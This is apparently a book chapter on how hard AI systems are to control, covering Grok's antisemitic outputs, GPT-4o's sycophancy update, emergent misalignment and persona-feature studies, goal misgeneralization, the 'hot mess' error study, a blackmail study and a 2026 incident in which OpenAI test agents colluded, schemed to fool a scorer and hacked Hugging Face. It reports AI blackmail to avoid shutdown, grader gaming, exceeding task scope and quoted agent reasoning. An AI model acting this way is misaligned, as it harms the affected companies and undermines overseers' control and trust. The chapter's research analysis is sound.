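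Musk was still unhappy with Grok's answers in June. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reports that he wrote that models contained "far too much garbage". He planned to use the next Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI added an instruction that weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" as long as they were well substantiated.

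By Tuesday 8 July Grok was calling itself MechaHitler. The Intercept (2025) reports that Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and repeatedly suggested that the political left was disproportionately made up of people with names it took to be Jewish. xAI deleted the new instruction that day and began removing posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI also said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts it. That evening xAI paused Grok's replies.

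xAI's fuller explanation, a few days later, blamed different instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back a set of discarded instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI experimented to find out which lines mattered and named three, which Willison (2025) quotes:

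- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances and to reinforce whatever leanings users had shown, including hate speech in the same thread. The company deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

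xAI did not list the instruction that most news reports had blamed. eWeek reports that the offensive posts seem to have started only after the prompt changes of that weekend and the following days, which fits either explanation. The two sets of instructions were similar and overlapped in time, so nobody outside xAI can separate their effects.

### A careless instruction or a system that resists steering

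Musk gave more than one explanation. He said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and PC Gamer quotes him blaming "a system prompt regression", meaning a change that brought back an old fault. But according to MIRI, which cites Grok as a sign that AI is hard to control, he also complained that he had adjusted the system prompt without success and that the problem lay deeper, in the underlying model. MIRI paraphrases this complaint and does not date it.

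Musk was probably complaining about Grok's politics more than about MechaHitler. In a 13 July post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that the internet contains far more left-wing "bullshit" than right-wing, and he had previously blamed "woke" training text for answers he disliked. If MIRI's paraphrase is accurate, Musk owned the company and could change any instruction, but still could not get the political tone he wanted. Marcus had already written in June that "even Elon can't" control these systems.

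Some details of the July failure also suggest that xAI could not steer Grok. None of the instructions that xAI or the press blamed mentions Jews or Hitler, and the one added that weekend required substantiation, which Grok's posts lacked. xAI had to run experiments to learn which sentences in its instructions had caused the posts. Its next model, Grok 4, soon behaved unexpectedly too. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme, much as Bing could retrieve reports of Sydney's outbursts. When they asked what it thought, it looked up Musk's opinions. As part of its remedy, xAI added another instruction, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (quoted in Willison, 2025).

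On the other reading, Grok did roughly what xAI told it to do. A chatbot that copies the tone of a thread, tries to be engaging and does not worry about giving offence will write hateful things in a hateful thread. There is also little sign that xAI tried hard to prevent this. Fortune had noted in February that Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors. xAI announced a ban on hate speech after the posts appeared, so it presumably had no effective ban before.

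xAI went further and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in the apology quoted by iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). An experiment on a different model makes this doubtful. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, put the first two of xAI's three lines, word for word, into the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asked it eight open-ended questions. The lines did not make its answers malicious. But they drew many malicious answers from copies of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on insecure computer code, with a system prompt calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant". Nobody showed GPT-4.1 a thread full of hatred, so the comparison with Grok is loose. Still, the same words were harmless in one model and harmful in another with different training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does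 Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, likewise thought that both training and instructions had probably played a part.

Carelessness seems to explain most of the episode. xAI had discarded the instructions and then reintroduced them by mistake, which is weak evidence about what a careful developer could achieve. The size of the effect is evidence that AI systems are hard to control, because xAI evidently could not predict what the instructions would do, even though it could choose their wording.

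### How user ratings taught ChatGPT to flatter

OpenAI was more careful than xAI, and its published rules discouraged flattery, but on 24 and 25 April 2025 it released the flattering update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

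OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including signals for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to make better use of the model's memory of past conversations and of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

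An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in the mixture can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Training therefore switches from favouring candour to favouring flattery when the weight w rises above one third. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 reverses what the model learns on every subject where users prefer praise.

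OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The trial with a small group of users relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, which are close to what the new signal had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please raters was likely to pass. The expert testers' doubts were mostly about the model's tone.

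By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. As with the guessing that benchmarks encourage, the model had learned something that OpenAI rewarded. The harder question for control is whether a developer can predict which other behaviours will change when it adjusts a measure or adds training examples.

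### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In an experiment published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer whose code had a security hole and came with no warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers contained praise for Nazis, lies about facts or dangerous medical advice, none of which had appeared in the training examples. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

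Dubiński and colleagues, who include Betley, describe the two comparison groups. One group of models learned from the same requests answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither group became broadly misaligned. Since the second group had learned to write the same insecure code, the code alone could not explain the effect. Betley's team suggested that writing insecure code for someone who has not asked for it implies malicious intent, and that the model had generalised this intent.

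The original model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected for showing interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though 6% is still a lot for a change that involved only code.

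The teaching comparison has held up less well. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, the model again gave almost no malicious answers to the plain questions. But when they worded the questions as requests for class material, like the requests in the training data, 7.1% of its answers were malicious. Models trained on secure code gave almost no malicious answers with either wording. The legitimate purpose in the training examples had apparently limited the bad behaviour to similar requests without removing it.

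### Later replications

OpenAI reproduced the effect within months. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, money and other subjects also produced it. One model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar result. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly malicious.

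Some replications found high rates of misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions outside the training subject and reports that 27% of answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 35% after bad financial advice and 27% after dangerous advice about sports.

Schreiber and Goldstein had much less success with insecure code. They trained each of twelve open models of various sizes twice on secure code and twice on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were clearly worse after insecure code both times, and three more were worse once. One of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down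 with a gun. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another study of open models in which the rate stayed well under 1%.

The effect is therefore real but far from universal, and it depends heavily on the training examples. Bad advice seems to produce it more readily than bad code. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were more susceptible, which would be a problem for companies whose best models are large. But the effect doesn't require a large model. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

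### A persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features like those that Anthropic's researchers adjusted in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked in three steps:

1. Record the activity of 2.1 million features on the same questions before and after the bad training.
2. Select the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
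3. Turn each one up in the original model, to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and turn the most effective ones down in the misaligned models, to see whether that suppressed them.

The most effective feature is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models the researchers examined from the aligned ones.

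Their explanation is that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. Training can easily make bad code or bad advice more likely by strengthening the villain, but the villain also has views on many other subjects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. By adjusting single features, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. Among a million web documents, those most closely linked to the features included many stories about villains and domination.

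The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples of secure code, it gave malicious answers 0.1% of the time, all from one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some faults did not fully return to their original level.

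The researchers found a likely cause of emergent misalignment, tested it by intervening in the model, and largely undid the damage, whereas nobody managed anything comparable for Sydney. Their result is a strong argument against treating emergent misalignment as proof that trained systems are beyond control.

### Whether repair amounts to control

To look for misbehaviour that the usual tests miss, Dubiński and colleagues added a system prompt instructing the model to format its answer as a Python string, as if it were code. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight questions.

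| Training | Plain questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations, mixed | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations, mixed | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in harmless examples mostly hid the problem, so a developer that tested that model only with plain questions would have thought it safe. Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked far better, though the problem still appeared about ten times as often with the coding prompt as without it. This supports OpenAI's claim that repair works, although the repair here was incomplete.

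*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how quick the repair is. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to repair it, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent speed disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. This is a reason to check whether a few examples have changed a model's character or mainly its style. It does not refute OpenAI's result, because the researchers studied only one model in detail and OpenAI's experiment used different examples.

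Preventing misalignment would be better evidence of control than repairing it, and Schreiber and Goldstein offer a way to do so. They saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. But they chose the stopping point by comparing each model with a matching model trained on secure code, which a developer would have no reason to train if it did not know its examples were faulty.

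OpenAI's persona feature might help here, because it became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the ordinary tests showed no misalignment. But Wang and colleagues call theirs a relatively easy case. They already knew what bad behaviour to look for, had questions that brought it out and were studying a brief period of extra training. OpenAI had no such questions for flattery in April 2025 and took about three days of public use to recognise the problem. xAI took most of a day to stop Grok. Both companies could find the fault because it appeared in ordinary conversation. A fault that appears only when someone asks for an answer in the form of a Python string could go unnoticed for much longer.

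## Random error or the wrong goal: the "hot mess" study of 2026

The flattering version of ChatGPT made the same kind of error with a great many users, while DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for the same man. Consistent error like ChatGPT's is closer to what many people fear from more powerful AI, which is that it will competently pursue the wrong goal. In 2026, researchers measured how much of language models' error is consistent and how much is random, and found that the random share is larger when models reason or act for longer. Their measurements only weakly support the conclusions they also drew about the dangers of future AI.

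### A program that kept its skill and ignored the coin

The clearest example of competent failure comes from a video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs to play CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the programs still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

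The researchers rewarded the program for reaching the coin, as they intended, but on every training level moving right earned the same points and seems to have been easier to learn. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the program kept its skill on the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. A program that simply played badly would have died or got stuck, and they counted those outcomes separately.

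A low score alone doesn't show that a program has the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the program's moves. Either it is pursuing some reward, though perhaps not the intended one, or it is following a rule without any aim. If the first explanation makes the moves more probable and the score is low, they count the failure as goal misgeneralization. They calculated these probabilities for a simple grid world. For the video games, they looked for a wrong goal that would fit the behaviour. In CoinRun they also compared two possible goals, and "go right" fitted better than "go to the wall".

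Other games gave similar results. In one, a program needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned points. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the program still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. Another program learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Choosing the gem was an error only if the developer cared about the shape and not the colour, and the training had not distinguished between the two.

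The CoinRun error was easy to prevent. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the program much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to handle coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with another method, in which a program kept learning on the changed levels without reward information from them.

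These remedies make the case weaker evidence that AI is hard to control. But Langosco and colleagues had created the ambiguity on purpose, so they knew what to vary. A language model's developer, by contrast, has to guess which of many features happen to go together in the training data.

They suggest that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent system causes accidents, while a skilled one with the wrong goal can use its skill to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. How much this matters depends on whether very capable systems will tend to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal.

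### The conjecture that smarter things are less consistent

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that they will. In the common story of AI catastrophe, a highly intelligent system has a slightly wrong goal and pursues it so single-mindedly that it overthrows governments in the process. He pointed out that this story assumes the system will be "supercoherent", or far more consistent than any person or institution. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they undermine their own plans and keep changing their goals. He conjectured that more intelligent things generally behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory.

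He tested it with 14 scientists he knew. Some of them drew up a list of 60 organisms, famous people, institutions and machine learning models. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single, fixed set of goals could explain each one's behaviour. Among living things, among institutions and among models, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

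Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently from one another. He also thought they might have judged a clever creature incoherent only because they couldn't follow what it was doing.

In an online discussion of his essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader suggested that the choice of institutions had distorted the result. Institutions can become well known by being clever or by being well organised, and few that are neither would make the list. The two qualities would therefore seem opposed within the list even if they were unrelated in institutions generally.

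A more basic objection is that an incoherent system can still be dangerous. Gwern, who had guessed at the cause of Sydney's behaviour, made this point in the same discussion by rewriting the argument from an amoeba's point of view. The amoeba takes comfort in how muddled humans are, but humans still kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. In another reply, Langosco proposed asking how much influence a system has over its surroundings, whether or not it is a hot mess.

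Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this when he suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the system becomes five times as effective. By this formula, growing incoherence stops a system from becoming more effective only if coherence falls at least as fast as capability rises, and rankings cannot show how fast either one changes.

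### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace the rankings with measurements. He, Alexander Hägele and three others reported the results in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They split a model's error in a way that statisticians have long used:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its separate answers scatter around that average. In the classical use, researchers train a model many times and compare the copies. Hägele's team instead gave one finished model the same question many times. They then calculated

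error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

after adding up each quantity over all the questions. The result is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and it approaches 1 when nearly all the error comes from variance. It describes the make-up of the error and not the amount, so a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at once.

Consider a question with four options, and write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppose a model picks the right option 10% of the time and the second option 90% of the time. Its average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). Using squared error,

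bias² = (1 − 0.1)² + (0 − 0.9)² = 1.62

For the variance, multiply the chance of picking each option by the chance of not picking it, and add up the results:

variance = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The total error is 1.80, and 0.18/1.80 gives an error-incoherence of 0.10. Now suppose another model picks the right option 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. The same steps give

bias² = 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48

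variance = 0.4 × 0.6 + 3 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.72

and an error-incoherence of 0.72/1.20 = 0.60. The table adds a third model, which is nearly always right.

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 10%, one wrong option 90% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| Right 40%, each wrong option 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Right 90%, one wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

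The first two rows give sensible scores. The third is awkward because that model's wrong answers are all identical, yet it gets the highest score for incoherence. The formula counts switching between the right answer and one particular wrong answer as variance. By this measure, a model that sabotaged a job the same way in one run out of ten would also score high for incoherence.

Splitting error into bias and variance is still useful for deciding what to do about it. Averaging four separate answers divides the variance by four and leaves the bias unchanged. This cuts the total error from 1.20 to 0.66 for the second model in the table, but only from 1.80 to about 1.67 for the first. The team confirmed the pattern with OpenAI's o4-mini, collecting 320 answers to each question and averaging up to 32 at a time. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. An agent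 often can't use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a customer's files can't be repeated and averaged.

### What the team found

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. Some of these were leading models in the summer of 2025, but companies have since released much stronger ones. The models answered difficult science questions from the GPQA test and general knowledge questions from MMLU. They also fixed bugs in real software and answered some of the questions about self-preservation and similar subjects that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. The team collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. For the bug fixes, they recorded which automated checks each attempt passed. Their main results use a logarithmic measure of error, but squared error gave similar results.

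The most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with length, across the tasks and leading models tested, when the team sorted questions by how much reasoning the models produced or how many actions they took. When repeatedly asked a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answer options on almost every attempt. The team chose this extreme example for its high variance.

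The results for model size were mixed. On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they made less consistent errors, although this trend was noisy. The team repeated the test with Gemma 3 and Llama 3, two other families of open models. On the hardest questions, larger Gemma models also tended to make less consistent errors, but larger Llama models did not.

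To study goal-seeking more directly, the team trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The team concluded that the larger networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

The team took this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. In their summary of *The Hot Mess of AI* on Anthropic's website, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

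They did not dismiss steady error. They divide bias into two parts:

- the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded
- the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developer wanted

The CoinRun program had the first problem, since its reward was correct, and the flattering ChatGPT mostly had the second. The team thinks their own tasks largely avoided the second problem because they have clear right answers. The team worries that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting error will come to dominate, because a more capable model will achieve the wrong goal more reliably. They therefore want researchers to give relatively more attention to reward hacking and badly chosen training goals.

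### Whether the measurements support the conclusion

The most detailed criticism came from the online writer RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He argued that the team had emphasised the results that supported its thesis. He wrote that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the comparisons by size. With Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. He thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise.

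RobertM is mostly right about language models, where the experiments show no clear overall trend with size. The small networks and the 2023 survey still support the team, but both are weak evidence. The survey only recorded opinions. As RobertM argues, a small network that misses the bottom of the bowl has a bias because it isn't good enough at the task, not because it is pursuing another goal. The same could be true of a language model that always repeats a popular myth. Steady error therefore doesn't prove that a model has the wrong goal. The third row of the table also shows that a high incoherence score doesn't prove that failures are random.

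His other main complaint was that the word "incoherent" suggests confusion in ordinary English. He imagined a powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would count as extremely incoherent but would hardly ever make a mistake, and he saw no reason to find its incoherence reassuring. It would be somewhat reassuring if the rare mistakes pointed in different directions, because separate copies of the model would then be less likely to work towards the same bad end, but the score alone cannot show whether the mistakes differ in this way.

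The team also argued on theoretical grounds that incoherence is to be expected, because systems that steadily pursue one fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible systems, and getting one should take considerable effort. In an answer included in RobertM's post, Claude Opus 4.5 points out that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Companies are making the effort, since they want agents that can finish long and difficult jobs. Their effort doesn't settle what the remaining failures will look like, because developers mostly train models to make fewer errors of any kind.

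One of the study's authors replied under the post, agreeing that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author listed two other properties that the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The author also accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

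The team then revised the paper to mostly use the term "error-incoherence", and changed the website summary to call the results "a piece of evidence" instead of "evidence". The summary also describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. But in the abstract, the team still predicts that AI will be less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal than to cause occasional accidents.

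RobertM did not dispute the finding about length. Models reason for longer on harder questions, however, so the incoherence may come from difficulty rather than length. The team controlled for this by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were considerably more incoherent.

This comparison rules out the simplest explanation but leaves others. Suppose a question has one obvious wrong answer that takes three steps to reach and a few other tempting wrong answers that take ten. Nearly all short attempts would reach the obvious answer, while long ones would be divided among the others. The question itself would then make the errors in long attempts more varied, even if thinking for longer did not make the model less consistent.

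The study's own results count against the idea that longer thinking causes the inconsistency. When the team used a setting that allows more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A long attempt seems to be partly a sign that the model is struggling, so length is still useful for predicting which attempts will be erratic.

A single score also combines failures that need different remedies. An agent repairing software may lose track of an instruction it received at the start, delete a folder without first opening the file showing that the folder is in use, or choose badly despite having all the relevant information. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should help in the first case, but would do little for an agent that gives the instruction too little weight. Researchers could test for these differences by repeating failed runs with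 the missing information supplied. Failures that continued would be better evidence of wrong priorities than the bias and variance figures are.

### What each kind of error means for control

Random and consistent errors both show a lack of control. A model that answers the same question differently on every attempt is not reliable. If an agent wipes a company's database, the company is harmed even if the agent would have done something else on the next run. The CoinRun program was reliable on the levels it was trained on, but its developers lost control of it when the situation changed.

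Only consistent error supports the fear that a system will work against people, because a harmful plan with many steps needs many actions that serve the same end. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of failing irrecoverably. A system pursuing a harmful goal through this plan would have a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of completing it.

The same error rate would also ruin any useful job of 100 steps, so a company that wants to sell agents for such jobs has to make them far more dependable. If it cuts the chance of failure at each step to 0.1%, an agent will complete about 90% of its 100-step plans, whatever their purpose. Random error is therefore a poor safeguard, since developers have strong commercial reasons to remove it. The remaining risk depends on whether they also correct any wrong goals.

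There is some reason to hope they will, because bias fell faster than variance as the small networks grew. But the team had trained those networks towards the correct target and tested them on the same kind of problem. The CoinRun program also did well while the coin stayed at the end of the level, so measuring its bias and variance there would not have revealed that it was ignoring the coin. Tests of this kind can miss a wrong goal that affects behaviour only when the situation changes. Researchers can learn more from cases in which capable agents could act in ways nobody had planned, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the laboratory tests in which models resorted to blackmail.

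## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Because the agents were skilled, the attack is better evidence about control than Sydney's threats or Galactica's invented papers. But OpenAI had run the test carelessly, and people still dispute how much the models are to blame. A year earlier, researchers had deliberately put models in a situation where they might act against their employer.

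### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a study published by Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email for a fictional firm, and the messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. With one version of the prompt, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it.

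The usual objection is that the scenario left the models few other choices. Lynch and colleagues accepted much of this. They deliberately limited the options so that a model had to choose between failure and harm, and they presented the affair and the shutdown so close together that blackmail was an obvious next step. They also knew of no case in which a model had done this in real use.

The models may also have suspected a test. In one variation, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, although its stated belief may not have driven its choice.

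The study shows that models from several developers would do serious harm when cornered, but it cannot show how often they would do so in situations not designed to corner them.

### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack software through a specified flaw. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI wanted to measure the upper limit of its models' abilities so that it could design suitable safeguards before a release. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the open internet.

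About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It also left out the system prompts that its commercial products use to tell agents to stay within bounds, and a feature called auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI had good reason to remove the filters, which would have blocked the test. It is less clear why measuring hacking skill required leaving out an instruction to stay within bounds.

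*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

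Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs could not be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. An agent given an impossible task could give up or look for another way to get a passing score.

### What the agents did and what they were after

On 8 July some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal system they shared. About 1,200 eventually joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved.

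Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive this scorer rather than simply submitting the answers. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have got full marks immediately.

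The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents sought private data there that might show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, hundreds of them dropped other projects to join, and over 90% of those then active on the board took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

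Early on 12 July, most of the leading agents stopped running, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July.

Early accounts made the agents look rather innocent. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and might not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

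The transcripts support the part about caution better than the part about innocence. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Finding answers was also only part of the motive. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them.

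A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and avoided it. Another asked the board whether to email a real researcher for access to some data, and a third vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a person. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it.

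More surprisingly, agents often gave up their own chance of passing so they could run risky experiments for the group. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and one researcher suggested that this training might explain the behaviour. Agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, their apparent loyalty to other agents came from teamwork training that carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it.

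The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever agent they were studying, a weakness the investigators describe at length. The same agents produced the counts of motives, which nobody checked in detail. The evidence that the message board existed and the attack happened is much stronger, because the messages themselves survive. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, but the investigators say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

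### Warnings and rewards before July

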